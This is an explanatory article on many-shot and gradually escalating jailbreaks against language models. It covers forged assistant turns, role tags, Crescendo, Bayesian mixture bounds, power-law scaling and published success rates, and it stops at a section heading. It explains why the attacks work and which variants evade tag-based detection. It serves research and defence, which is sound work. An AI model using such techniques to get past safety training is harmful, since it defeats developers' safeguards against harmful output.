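# Many-shot and gradually escalating jailbreaks: how examples in a prompt override a language model's safety training

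## What the attack is and what it exploits

A jailbreak is any input that gets a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to do what its safety training should prevent. In many-shot jailbreaking, the attacker writes a long prompt full of examples in which an assistant answers harmful requests, and ends it with their own harmful request. With enough examples, the model often continues the pattern and answers instead of refusing. The attack needs only ordinary readable text. In a related attack, the attacker starts with a harmless conversation and moves towards the harmful request in small steps.

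Both attacks depend on in-context learning, a language model's ability to pick up a pattern from examples in its prompt without changing its weights (the numbers set during training). The attacks are hard to prevent mainly because users rely on the same ability every day.

### How a chat model reads a prompt

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The software around the model picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the step. The context window is the maximum number of tokens the model can take in at once. *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), the AI company Anthropic's public summary of its research on the attack, puts a typical window at about 4,000 tokens at the start of 2023, roughly the length of a long essay. By April 2024, some models could take in 1,000,000 tokens or more, the length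 of several long novels, which left room for hundreds of examples in one prompt.

A conversation reaches the model as a single run of tokens too. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains that code called the chat template joins the messages and adds special tokens, the role tags, to mark where each one begins, where it ends and whose it is. The system role holds the developer's standing instructions, the user role holds what the person types, and the assistant role holds the model's replies. In Lambert's example, the system message asks for answers in the style of a pirate, and the user asks how many helicopters a human can eat in one sitting. The template then opens an assistant message, which the model fills token by token until it produces the token that ends the message. If the user writes again, the model receives the whole conversation again, with its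 first reply now between the two user messages as text under an assistant tag.

The model therefore has no separate record of its earlier outputs. If an attacker wrote the assistant's earlier replies, those replies have the same tags as real ones.

Models learn what the tags mean from training. According to Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, a model usually learns to treat system text as authoritative and to expect almost anything from user text, including typos, insults and harmful requests. Assistant text in training is usually the model's own, and it shows the assistant following instructions while keeping within limits on harm. A forged reply in which the assistant ignores those limits carries the same tag. Models also use the style of the text as a cue. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) measured how models represent roles internally and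 found that user-style text still registers as user text inside tags that mark it as tool output. The effect was stronger for assistant-style text. Correcting the tags therefore may not settle who the model takes to be speaking.

### Learning from examples and learning to refuse

Suppose a prompt contains the lines "dog – chien" and "house – maison", and ends with "bread –". A capable model will continue with "pain", the French word for bread, without being told to translate. Each completed pair is a demonstration, or shot, and a prompt with n of them is an n-shot prompt.

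Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) named in-context learning in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* and measured it in GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights. GPT-3's context window of 2,048 tokens could hold 10 to 100 demonstrations. The model answered 64.3% of the trivia questions in TriviaQA correctly with only an instruction, 68.0% with one demonstration and 71.2% with as many as the context window could hold. The weights were identical in all three runs. Larger models also tended to gain more from demonstrations.

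How this works inside the model is still a research question. One common account treats the examples as evidence about which task is under way:

P(answer | examples, query) = Σ P(answer | task, query) × P(task | examples), summed over the possible tasks.

When a prompt contains two examples of text paired with its French translation, "translate into French" is by far the most likely task, so the model translates the next item into French. In a jailbreak, the examples are evidence of what kind of assistant is speaking. A long list of harmful questions with helpful answers suggests an assistant that answers everything.

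Safety training pulls the other way. A model fresh from its first training stage, which consists of predicting text from a huge collection, only continues what it reads. Developers then turn it into an assistant. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the work that produced OpenAI's InstructGPT, set out three steps that later recipes have extended:

1. Supervised fine-tuning: the developers train the model on example requests with good answers, so that it learns to produce such answers.
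2. Reward modelling: people compare pairs of answers, and a second model learns to give the preferred answer a higher score. In the standard version that Lambert presents, the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), where r is the score. A lead of 2 points corresponds to a preference of about 88%.
3. Reinforcement learning: the model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the weights so that high-scoring answers become likelier.

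The model learns to refuse in the same way. The example answers include polite refusals of harmful requests, and the scoring favours a refusal over a harmful answer. This training produces a strong tendency to refuse rather than a fixed rule. After a harmful request, the tokens that open a refusal have a high probability, and those that open a harmful answer have a very low one. Demonstrations in the prompt affect the same probabilities, so whether the model still refuses depends on which has more influence in that prompt, the training or the demonstrations.

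### The three forms of the attack

In one form of the attack, the attacker puts a few forged question-and-answer pairs before the real request, and in each pair the assistant complies. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2023) studied this form in *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations*. The pairs don't have to be about the same topic as the real request, because they are meant to make the model more willing to comply in general.

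Many-shot jailbreaking puts hundreds of forged demonstrations in a prompt. Anil, Durmus and colleagues presented it in *Many-shot Jailbreaking* at the NeurIPS conference in 2024. Anthropic's summary reports that the model still refused after a handful of forged dialogues but answered after a very large number, up to 256 in its tests. As the number of dialogues grew, a harmful answer became more likely, following a power law, a regular curve that also describes in-context learning on harmless tasks.

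**Escalation.** This attack depends on the order of the messages, with each request going slightly further than the last. *Great, Now Write an Article About That* (Russinovich, Salem and Eldan, 2024) describes a version called Crescendo, in which a person holds a real conversation with the model, so the model itself writes every assistant message. An attacker can also forge a conversation that escalates in the same way and submit it all at once.

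All three leave open whether a model picks up a general habit of saying yes from a compliant assistant, or something specific to harmful requests. Dai and Patel (2026), in *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, tested this on four open-weight models by mixing harmful and harmless demonstrations in prompts of 4 to 128 shots. They supplied the demonstrations as earlier turns of the conversation and then asked one of 1,404 harmful questions, each with two random draws of demonstrations. The mix made a large difference, which it would not have done if only the habit of saying yes mattered. In Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3.1-32B and Gemma-4-31B, compliance generally rose with the share of harmful demonstrations. When Dai and Patel held the number of harmful demonstrations fixed and added harmless ones, compliance fell in Llama and Gemma and stayed about level in OLMo.

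The fourth model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, kept refusing at nearly every mix and length. Dai and Patel suspect that its developers trained it against this specific attack, but they could not check. Susceptibility in 2026 therefore depends heavily on the model. Dai and Patel did not test the largest commercial systems, so their results provide no direct evidence about them.

They also compared versions of OLMo from different points in its training. After supervised fine-tuning alone, harmless demonstrations raised compliance with harmful requests, but after a later stage of training on preferences between answers, they no longer did. OLMo, at least, seems to learn how to be helpful and when to stop helping at different stages of training.

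### Why the override is temporary

The attack does not change the model itself, so once the forged text is out of the context, the next user gets the same refusals as before. The override can return if an application saves the conversation and sends it again, because the demonstrations are sent with it.

Fine-tuning a model on harmful data is a different matter. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, took 10 to 100 harmful requests with harmful answers and trained two models of the time on them, Llama-2-7b-Chat and GPT-3.5 Turbo. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, 10 examples and less than $0.20 were enough to make the model answer nearly any harmful instruction. Fine-tuning of this kind looks for a change Δθ to the weights θ that makes the sum of −log p(answer | request; θ + Δθ) over the examples as small as possible. In many-shot jailbreaking Δθ is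 zero. The examples sit to the right of the bar, among the things the model reads before it answers:

p(final answer | request 1, answer 1, …, request n, answer n, final request; θ)

*Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) still considers even limited harmful fine-tuning a substantial threat to safety training. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) connects the two attacks theoretically by interpreting the effect of the demonstrations as an adaptation, similar to fine-tuning, that happens while the model processes the prompt. The similarity is limited, because Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on harmless data also weakened refusals somewhat, whereas harmless demonstrations in the prompt strengthened them in two of Dai and Patel's four models.

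Some writers call attacks through examples "poisoning". *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, uses the word for cases where someone slips bad examples into a context and so corrupts the output. In *Data Poisoning for In-context Learning* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2024), the victim is an honest user who draws demonstrations from a dataset, for instance to sort film reviews into positive and negative. The attacker, who doesn't know which model the user will run, swaps words or letters in part of that dataset to make the answers wrong. GPT-4's accuracy fell by about 10%. In *Universal Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024), the attacker controls all the demonstrations and hides a trigger sentence in some of them, while users can only submit queries. In both cases a third party deceives the user, whereas in a many-shot or escalating jailbreak the user is the attacker and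 gets past the developer's safeguard.

### Who can mount it

Forging assistant messages usually requires access to an API, the interface through which software sends requests to a model. Anil and colleagues note that the plain version of their attack needs one because ChatGPT and Claude.ai do not let users insert an invented dialogue history. Supplying earlier messages is a normal feature of an API. Anthropic's current developer guide, *Using the Messages API*, explains that each request by default carries the whole conversation, and that the earlier assistant messages need not come from Claude. Developers have good reasons to write these messages themselves, such as showing the model the format they want.

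For Claude models newer than the 4.5 generation, Anthropic rejects requests that end with a partly written assistant reply for the model to continue, so developers can't supply the first words of an answer. They can still include invented replies earlier in the conversation. This restriction can't be enforced on open-weight models, because whoever runs the model also controls the chat template.

Escalation in a real conversation requires much less of the attacker. Russinovich and colleagues carried out Crescendo by hand through normal use of public chat services, with no knowledge of the models' internals. They needed an API only to automate it. Blocking forged histories therefore does not stop this kind of escalation, and a provider's threat model, the account of who might attack and with what means, should include anyone with access to a chat window.

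### How experiments measure success

The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer, as decided by a stated judge. The choice of judge can change the rate a good deal, so rates from different judges are not directly comparable. Dai and Patel used WildGuard, a classifier that detects refusals, and counted every reply not flagged as a refusal as compliance, even if it was rambling or useless. Qi and colleagues had GPT-4 rate each answer for harm from 1 to 5 and reported how many got a 5. Russinovich and colleagues found that GPT-4 as a judge sometimes stated that an answer completed the harmful task but did not label it a success, so they added a second judge to review the first.

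The negative log-likelihood of a particular harmful answer is −ln P, where P is the probability the model gives that answer after a certain prompt. A lower value means the answer is more likely. Experimenters average the value over many requests and many random sets of demonstrations. They need access to the model's probabilities, and Anil and colleagues had to leave out Google DeepMind's models because they lacked that access.

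Its advantage is that it registers changes long before any harmful answer appears. Take an invented model that has only one possible harmful answer to each request, and test it on 100 requests, once each:

| Demonstrations in the prompt | Chance of the harmful answer | Expected harmful answers in 100 | Likely attack success rate | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0001 | 0% | 13.8 |
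| 64 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01 | 0% | 9.2 |
| 256 | 1 in 10 | 10 | about 10% | 2.3 |

Between 8 and 64 demonstrations, the harmful answer becomes a hundred times more likely. The measured success rate will almost certainly be zero at both points, because even at 64 demonstrations there is a 99% chance that none of the 100 requests produces a harmful answer. The negative log-likelihood of the harmful answer, however, falls by 4.6, so plotting it shows the trend.

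This is more complicated for real answers, because a model can word the same harmful content in countless ways. If an answer has 100 tokens and each has a probability of one half, its negative log-likelihood is 69. That looks very safe, but the model might still comply every time with different wording. The negative log-likelihood can also fall just because the demonstrations have taught the model the length and style of the expected answer. Ackerman and Panickssery therefore treat it as a proxy and check it by having the model write its own answers, which judges then evaluate.

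## The first few-shot attack and defence, 2023

In 2023, Wei and colleagues tested the few-shot form of the attack, which they called the In-Context Attack, and a defence built the same way. Their In-Context Defense also uses harmful requests but pairs each one with a refusal. The developer places these pairs at the start of every conversation.

The main test models were the 7-billion-parameter versions of Vicuna, Llama 2 and Qwen, and the June 2023 version of GPT-4. Newer models have long since replaced all four, so the success rates are now mainly of historical interest. Some of the tests are slightly later than 2023, because the current version of the paper uses HarmBench, a 2024 benchmark. Researchers still use the theory behind the attack and have since tested and revised it.

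### The attack on four models

For the demonstrations, Wei and colleagues drew 20 requests at random from AdvBench, a set of about 500 harmful requests, and took the harmful answers from Vicuna. They put 1 to 20 demonstrations in each prompt and averaged three runs. To judge a reply, they searched it for stock refusal phrases and also had a classifier rate it for harm. A person decided when the two methods disagreed. The attack success rates on AdvBench were:

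| Harmful demonstrations | Vicuna | Llama 2 | Qwen | GPT-4 (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 8% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| 5 | 45% | 12% | 43% | 1% |
| 10 | 87% | 58% | 50% | 46% |
| 15 | 89% | – | 55% | 79% |
| 20 | – | – | – | 81% |

The gaps mark prompts that were too long for the model. The three small models could take in only 4,096 tokens, and Llama 2's long system message left room for just 10 demonstrations.

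GPT-4 took the most demonstrations to jailbreak, but the attack's success rate then rose quickly, from 1% at 5 demonstrations to 79% at 15. On HarmBench, 20 demonstrations produced a success rate of 65%, although GPT-4 answered 11% of those requests with no attack. The best of the three other attacks compared on GPT-4 reached 43%.

The 58% rate for Llama 2 is less certain, because Zheng, Pang and colleagues got a rate near zero with plain demonstrations on the same model (*Improved Few-Shot Jailbreaking Can Circumvent Aligned Language Models and Their Defenses*, 2024).

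### Refusals as a defence

Wei and colleagues tested the defence mostly against other kinds of jailbreak. In a suffix attack, a program searches for a string of characters that makes the model less likely to refuse a harmful request when added to the end of it. An attacker who can't run the search on the target model can find a string on other models and transfer it. On Llama 2, a transferred suffix worked 21% of the time, and one refusal in the context cut that to 0%. Two refusals cut the rate from 60% to 4% on Vicuna, but only from 35% to 21% on Qwen. Against an attack in which a second model keeps rewording the request, two refusals cut the success rate from 26% to 2% on Llama 2, but only from 59% to 48% on Vicuna.

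These attackers did not take the defence into account. When attackers instead searched for a suffix with the refusals already in the prompt, the average success rate on the three open-weight models fell from 65% to 40%.

Adding two example refusals to the prompt made Vicuna only about 2% slower and barely changed its scores on GLUE and MT-Bench, two tests of general ability. Neither test is designed to detect over-refusal, so the scores do not rule out that the defence made the model refuse harmless questions that sound dangerous.

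One test on Vicuna combined the attack and the defence, placing the developer's refusals before the attacker's harmful demonstrations. Two refusals reduced the attack's success rate from 8% to 1% against one harmful demonstration, and from 87% to 56% against ten. An attacker with a larger context window can keep adding demonstrations, and Anil and colleagues later tested the defence against hundreds. Wei and colleagues also suggested placing the refusals after the existing conversation but did not test this. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* used that placement in 2026.

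### The model as a mixture

To explain why so few examples are enough, Wei and colleagues treat the model's probability distribution over text as a mixture of a harmful component and a safe one:

P = λ P_H + (1 − λ) P_S

Here λ is the weight of the harmful component before the model has read anything. Safety training makes λ small, but Wei and colleagues consider it unrealistic to reach exactly zero, since the training text contains harmful material. They then make three assumptions:

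- Both components give any request the same probability, so only the answers are evidence of which component is at work.
- Each component ignores the context. Demonstrations change the weights of the two components, but not the answers that either would produce.
- The components are easy to tell apart. The most likely harmful answer is more than e^Δ times as probable under the harmful component as under the safe one, and the most likely safe answer is more than e^Δ times as probable under the safe one.

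The rest is Bayes' rule. Before any demonstrations, the odds in favour of the harmful component are λ to 1 − λ. Every harmful demonstration multiplies those odds by more than e^Δ. If R is the expected harm of an answer on a scale from 0 to 1, then after k demonstrations the model's R is within (2/λ)e^(−kΔ) of the harmful component's own R. To make that gap no larger than ε, it is sufficient to have

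k ≥ (1/Δ)(ln 2 + ln 1/λ + ln 1/ε)

With the invented values Δ = 2 and ε = 0.1, the right-hand side is (0.69 + 13.82 + 2.30)/2 = 8.4 for a model with λ = 10⁻⁶, so 9 demonstrations are enough. For a model with λ = 10⁻¹², it is 15.3, so 16 are enough. The attacker needs only 7 more demonstrations against a model that is a million times safer at the start, because the bound depends on the logarithm of λ.

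The table follows the weight of the harmful component in both models, supposing that each demonstration multiplies the odds by exactly e²:

| Harmful demonstrations | Weight if λ = 10⁻⁶ | Weight if λ = 10⁻¹² |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% | 0.0000000001% |
| 5 | 2.2% | 0.000002% |
| 7 | 55% | 0.0001% |
| 9 | 98.5% | 0.007% |
| 14 | over 99.9% | 59% |
| 16 | over 99.9% | 98.7% |

The weight stays negligible at first and then rises steeply. GPT-4's results have roughly this shape, but Qwen's do not. The attack's success rate on Qwen was already 43% at 5 demonstrations and had reached only 55% at 15. One possible reason is that λ differs from request to request, which would flatten the average.

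### What the safe demonstrations can do

The bound for the defence has 1 − λ in place of λ:

k ≥ (1/Δ)(ln 2 + ln 1/(1 − λ) + ln 1/ε)

Because λ is tiny, the middle term is almost zero. With the same invented values, the result is 1.5, so 2 refusals are enough. Wei and colleagues point out that this fits their experiments, in which the defence needed far fewer examples than the attack.

This comparison makes the defence look stronger than it is, because the bound applies to a prompt with no harmful demonstrations. In such a prompt, the harmful component has a weight of only one in a million even before the developer adds any refusals. By the same arithmetic, a developer facing 9 harmful demonstrations needs 4 refusals to push that weight back below 10%, and one more for each harmful demonstration the attacker adds.

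Example refusals can also make a model less safe, which the mixture does not predict. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks*, combined three refusals with two kinds of system prompt and tested them against six older jailbreaks, such as role-play. When the system prompt described the assistant as safe and harmless, the refusals raised Qwen-7B's share of safe answers on AdvBench from 94.6% to 99.1%. When the prompt presented safe answering as the task, they lowered the share from 96.5% to 82.9%. For Qwen3-8B in its reasoning mode, refusals lowered the share under both prompts, from 90.8% to 77.6% with the first and from 77.4% to 61.5% with the second.

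Wang and colleagues suggest that examples reinforce a role but distract from a task. Their averages over four benchmarks give that explanation little support. Example refusals lowered the share of safe answers by 0.9 points with the role prompt and 4.0 points with the task prompt, but with both prompts the results varied by more than that from case to case. A developer would therefore have to test example refusals with their own model and system prompt.

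### Where the assumptions break down

The least realistic assumption is that each component ignores the context. Such a component could not itself learn a language, a format or a topic from examples in the prompt.

The Vicuna results suggest that a demonstration can have less effect when it follows others, although the assumption also implies that its effect stays the same. With 10 harmful demonstrations in the prompt, adding one refusal demonstration cut the success rate from 87% to 59%, but adding a second cut it only to 56%. This is weak evidence because it comes from one small model and the rates are averages over many requests.

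Harmful behaviour also looks more like the product of many components than of one, each covering part of its range. Anil and colleagues found that examples from one narrow topic did not make the model more willing to answer on a different topic, while a varied set did. If there were only one harmful component, examples on any harmful topic should carry over to every other. With many, a varied set would be needed to favour the broad ones.

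Finally, no one can measure λ and Δ directly in a real model. The bound explains why the number of examples needed for an attack grows slowly as models get safer, but developers can't use it to calculate how many examples their own model will withstand.

### Can a long enough prompt elicit anything?

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, had already derived a similar bound without assuming that the components ignore the context. They score every sentence from −1 to +1 on some behaviour, such as politeness, and split the model into a badly behaved component with weight α, which corresponds to λ above, and a well-behaved one. Both components may react to what they have read. The proof only needs the badly behaved component to remain distinguishable: however many of its sentences are already in the prompt, the next one must on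 average still favour it over the other component by more than β in log-probability. Suppose also that this component's average score is at most γ, a negative number, after any prompt. Then there is a prompt of

(1/β)(log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

sentences after which the whole model's average score is below γ + ε.

Under the theorem's conditions, a long enough prompt can elicit any behaviour that the model has some chance of showing. The theorem does not cover a model that has lost the behaviour completely, or one whose bad component becomes harmless after some prompts. The prompt must also fit in the context window. Wolf and colleagues note that limiting prompt length could in theory serve as a safeguard, but this protection has weakened as context windows have grown.

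They extend the result to three common precautions, and none of them removes the problem:

- If the developer puts a fixed safety prompt first, the attacker needs extra text in proportion to its length.
- If the attack takes place over a conversation, the model's own safe replies count as evidence for the well-behaved component, so the attacker has to write more in total than in a single prompt.
- If the system generates n answers and picks the best behaved, the attacker needs only (log n)/β more sentences.

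To test the theory, Wolf and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of Llama 2 13B on disagreeable statements to represent the bad component, then fed its sentences to the ordinary chat model. The fitted values predicted a change in behaviour after about 3 sentences, close to what they observed, and a safety prompt delayed the change by about one sentence. But a mild fault like disagreeableness may be far easier to induce than a willingness to help with weapons.

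Wolf and colleagues estimated that β was about five times larger for the chat model than for the same model before safety training. They conjecture that safety training may make bad behaviour rarer but also more distinct, so that each bad sentence in the prompt has more effect.

### Learning curves of safety-trained models

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, turned the mixture into a curve that they could fit to real models. In its simplest form, with two components, the expected probability of the next demonstrated answer after n examples is

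(ρ p^(Kn+1) + (1 − ρ) q^(Kn+1)) / (ρ p^(Kn) + (1 − ρ) q^(Kn))

The component that matches the demonstrations has starting weight ρ and assigns probability p to such an answer, while the other component assigns it probability q. ρ corresponds to λ, and ln(p/q) corresponds to Δ. The added number K lets one example count as more or less than one full update.

To see what safety training changes, Arora and colleagues used the fit to compare Llama 3.1 8B before and after instruction tuning, on harmful requests and personality questions. Tuning lowered the starting weight of the unsafe behaviours, but with enough examples their weight still rose and levelled off near its maximum. Anil and colleagues similarly found that ordinary safety training changed the intercept of their power law but did not reduce the exponent. These results do not fully agree with Wolf and colleagues' conjecture that training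 also makes each example more powerful.

A good fit does not prove that the model works this way inside. Across seven instruction-tuned models with 1 billion to 405 billion weights, three curves with no Bayesian basis fitted about as well as the Bayesian one, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. Arora and colleagues therefore say only that the models' behaviour is compatible with the Bayesian reading.

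Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, dropped the assumption that every example counts equally. In their model, the log-odds of the demonstrated behaviour after n examples are

b + γn^s

where b is the starting value, γ is the strength of the evidence and s is less than 1, so each new example adds less than the one before. They fitted this to three instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using up to 128 examples of an assistant answering yes-or-no questions in character, for instance as a psychopath. They also pushed the models' internal activations towards or away from the character, which has the effect of changing b. For degrees of pushing that they had left out of the fit, predicted and measured probabilities had a correlation of 0.98. The model also predicted well how many examples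 it took for the character to become the likelier answer.

The power s strongly affects how much protection safety training gives. With the same invented strength of 2 and the same two starting weights as before, if evidence adds up in full (s = 1), the harmful component overtakes the safe one after about 7 examples for λ = 10⁻⁶ and 14 for λ = 10⁻¹². With s = 1/2, it takes about 48 and 191, so cutting the starting weight a millionfold means the attacker needs 143 more examples instead of 7. The number is still finite, and Bigelow and colleagues tested only short answers from fairly small models, but the original bound probably understates how much a lower starting weight helps.

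All these curves depend on the number of examples, not their order. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested a closely related requirement. A Bayesian learner that treats examples as interchangeable should not, on average, change its predictions after reading further examples that it generated itself. They found that Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 violated this requirement in some settings with simple artificial data, and concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian.

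Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accepted that order effects rule out an exact match but measured how much worse they make the predictions. After 256 examples of a random binary sequence, the predictions of Qwen2.5-7B were on average only 0.020 bits worse than the ideal Bayesian ones, and those of the 14-billion-weight version 0.011 bits worse. Neither study used harmful requests. A small average gap on random sequences is also weak evidence that the gap stays small when an attacker chooses the order, as in escalation. The simple mixture cannot represent escalation at all.

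## Anthropic's many-shot experiments, 2024

Wei and colleagues ran most of their tests with 15 demonstrations or fewer because context windows were small. Anil and colleagues had larger context windows and used up to 256 demonstrations, so they could measure how the attack's success grows with prompt length and whether safety training holds at every length.

Anthropic published the work on 2 April 2024, after briefing other AI developers and adding some protections to its own systems. Anil and colleagues explained that the attack was simple enough for others to discover soon anyway. They also thought it was a good time to look for a fix, because models did not yet pose catastrophic risks.

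### The design

A model with no training to refuse wrote most of the demonstrations. The experimenters put them in random order, laid them out as an ordinary dialogue, added the test question at the end and sent everything as a single query. Because the order was random, these experiments contain no escalation. There were three kinds of task:

- **Malicious use:** requests for harmful help in four categories, namely violent or hateful content, deception, discrimination, and illegal or regulated goods.
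- **Malevolent personality:** yes-or-no questions that test for traits such as psychopathy and narcissism.
- **Insults:** 568 harmless questions, on subjects like cooking and guitars, to which the assistant in the demonstrations replies with abuse.

A model that complies with malicious-use requests might give someone dangerous information, so a high rate is more serious there than on the questions where the model only answers "yes" like a psychopath.

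In the malicious-use tests, Claude 2.0 was given about 12 labelled examples and sorted answers into refusals and potentially harmful replies. It agreed with human labels on about 98% of 2,000 test answers. The final questions were the same at every prompt length, and each shorter prompt was the last part of a longer one, so random selection had less effect on the differences between lengths.

### Success rates

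Most of the experiments used Claude 2.0, a model from 2023. Its rates of harmful answers to malicious-use requests were:

| Demonstrations | Violent or hateful | Deception | Discrimination | Illegal or regulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
| 8 | 0.4% | 1.2% | 0.8% | 0% |
| 16 | 0% | 5.9% | 2.0% | 0.4% |
| 32 | 3.9% | 18.4% | 8.2% | 11.7% |
| 64 | 13.7% | 36.7% | 33.2% | 31.3% |
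| 128 | 28.9% | 51.2% | 64.5% | 39.8% |
| 205 | 39.1% | 72.7% | 67.6% | 57.4% |

Anil and colleagues summarise their results as no effect at 5 shots and a consistent effect at 256. But at 205 shots, Claude 2.0 still refused between a quarter and three fifths of the malicious-use requests. The model also learned to insult people from fewer demonstrations than the summary suggests. About 8 were enough to produce insults in half of its answers, and 256 raised the rate above 90%.

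The longest malicious-use prompts had nearly 70,000 tokens, and the experimenters saw no plateau in the rate of harmful responses up to that length. Discrimination might be an exception, since its rate rose by only 3 percentage points between 128 and 205 demonstrations, but one category is not enough to tell a plateau from noise.

Anil and colleagues also put the personality questions to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B. Around 128 demonstrations were enough for all five models to adopt the harmful behaviour at rates close to 100%. Bigelow and colleagues describe how "no" is the answer that fits the trait in half of the questions, so a habit of saying yes can't explain this result. Bigelow and colleagues also reproduced the pattern on newer open-weight models. Anil and colleagues reported only personality results for the other companies' models, so their study does not show how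 often GPT-4 would have helped with a malicious request.

A separate part of the team repeated the malicious-use test with its own code on 200 HarmBench requests, using GPT-4 as the judge. With 128 demonstrations, the attack succeeded against Claude 2.0 31% of the time. The best of the other attacks HarmBench's developers had tried on this model succeeded 2% of the time. Combining many-shot prompts with other jailbreaks raised the rate to about 40%.

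### Demonstrations on a different topic

Someone who wants dangerous information may have no examples of it to put in a prompt. To test whether this protects the model, Anil and colleagues asked it for help with deception after showing it demonstrations on other topics. Demonstrations about discrimination alone did not jailbreak the model, but demonstrations from every category except deception worked about as well as a set that included deception.

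In most of the other categories, leaving out the target topic weakened the attack, but the success rate still rose with the number of demonstrations. The researchers suggest that a long and varied enough prompt might work for any request, but they did not build one, and four categories are a small sample of possible harmful requests. Still, a filter that only looks for demonstrations on the same topic as the final request would miss some successful attacks.

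### The power law

Success rates say little about short prompts, where they are almost all zero. Anil and colleagues therefore also measured the negative log-likelihood of harmful answers, averaged over many questions. On all three kinds of task it followed a power law:

negative log-likelihood = C·n^(−α) + K

Here n is the number of demonstrations. C, called the intercept, sets the height of the curve, and a larger C means that the harmful answer starts out less likely. The exponent α determines how fast the answer becomes more likely as demonstrations are added. K is a floor that the curve approaches as the prompt gets longer.

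If K is zero, taking logarithms gives

ln(negative log-likelihood) = ln C − α ln n

so the curve becomes a straight line with slope −α when both axes are logarithmic. Each doubling of the number of demonstrations then divides the negative log-likelihood by the same factor, 2^α. The early demonstrations do most of the work one by one, and an attacker has to keep doubling the prompt to make further progress at the same rate.

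Take an invented model with C = 20, α = 0.5 and K = 0, and a harmful answer that can be worded in only one way. At 16 shots, the negative log-likelihood is 20/√16 = 5, so the answer has a probability of e^(−5), or about 0.7%. At 256 shots it is 20/√256 = 1.25, which corresponds to 29%. The table compares this model with one whose intercept is twice as high and one whose exponent is half as large:

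| Demonstrations | C = 20, α = 0.5 | C = 40, α = 0.5 | C = 20, α = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.7% | 0.005% | 0.005% |
| 64 | 8% | 0.7% | 0.09% |
| 256 | 29% | 8% | 0.7% |
| 1,024 | 54% | 29% | 3% |
| 65,536 | 92% | 86% | 29% |

Doubling C means that the attacker needs 1,024 shots instead of 256 to reach 29%, four times as many. Halving α raises the number to 65,536. In general, the number of shots needed to bring the negative log-likelihood down to a level L is

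n = (C/L)^(1/α)

so halving α squares the number. How much a higher intercept helps also depends on α. With α = 0.5, doubling C multiplies the required number of shots by 4, but with α = 0.1 it multiplies it by 1,024. For a model with a flat curve and a limited context window, a higher intercept might therefore be enough.

The formula gives an infinite value at n = 0. To describe short prompts better, Anil and colleagues also fitted a bounded version, C(1 + n/n_c)^(−α) + K, which stays finite with no demonstrations. They caution that it may fit better simply because it has one more number to adjust, n_c.

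The table's conversion to probabilities does not work for long answers, because a model can word them in many ways. On the malicious-use tasks, the measured values for Claude 2.0 were between roughly 400 and 560 with 1 to 64 demonstrations, but the model complied with 14% to 37% of the requests with 64 demonstrations.

### The same curve on harmless tasks

Anil and colleagues then gave Claude 2.0's base model harmless demonstrations from six sets of questions, including TriviaQA (trivia) and LogiQA (logic puzzles). The negative log-likelihood of the demonstrated kind of answer again followed power laws.

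"Many-shot Jailbreaking" presents the similar power laws as some evidence that the attack and ordinary in-context learning use related mechanisms. This evidence is fairly weak, since very different processes can produce power laws. If the mechanisms are the same, though, developers will find it hard to remove the weakness without also making the model worse at learning from a user's legitimate examples.

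### What changes the curve

A developer might try to detect the attack by looking for user and assistant tags repeated inside one message. Anil and colleagues tested how much the attack depends on these tags by swapping them, translating them, or replacing them with "Question" and "Answer". On the insults task, these changes moved the intercept but hardly affected the exponent. The changes did not weaken the attack and may have strengthened it, possibly because the model's safety training had not covered such formats.

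The model's internal activations suggest that it infers from the conversation which role an unfamiliar tag stands for. The experimenters computed the average difference between activations at assistant tags and at user tags in 1,000 conversations, which gave them a direction in the model's representations that separates the two roles. They then replaced the tags in 100 other conversations with unrelated words. Over the first few exchanges, the representations of these words moved towards those of the roles they stood for, even when the assistant spoke first, which is unusual in training. The model can therefore still work out the roles from the text if a defence only removes or checks tags.

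Across several model sizes in the Claude 2.0 family, larger models had larger exponents on many tasks, so they needed fewer demonstrations. Anil and colleagues considered this particularly worrying because larger models could also do the most harm.

But the exponent does not always depend on size. For an older family of models with up to 52 billion weights, Anil and colleagues could fit the results on TruthfulQA and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with a single exponent for all sizes, and only the floor changed with size. The same formula did not fit the results on the psychopathy questions. Bigelow and colleagues later found that Llama 3.1 70B took on a demonstrated personality after only a few examples, while smaller models often needed more. This is consistent with the original finding, but their comparison did not separate the exponent from the starting point.

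### A slow curve or a sudden switch?

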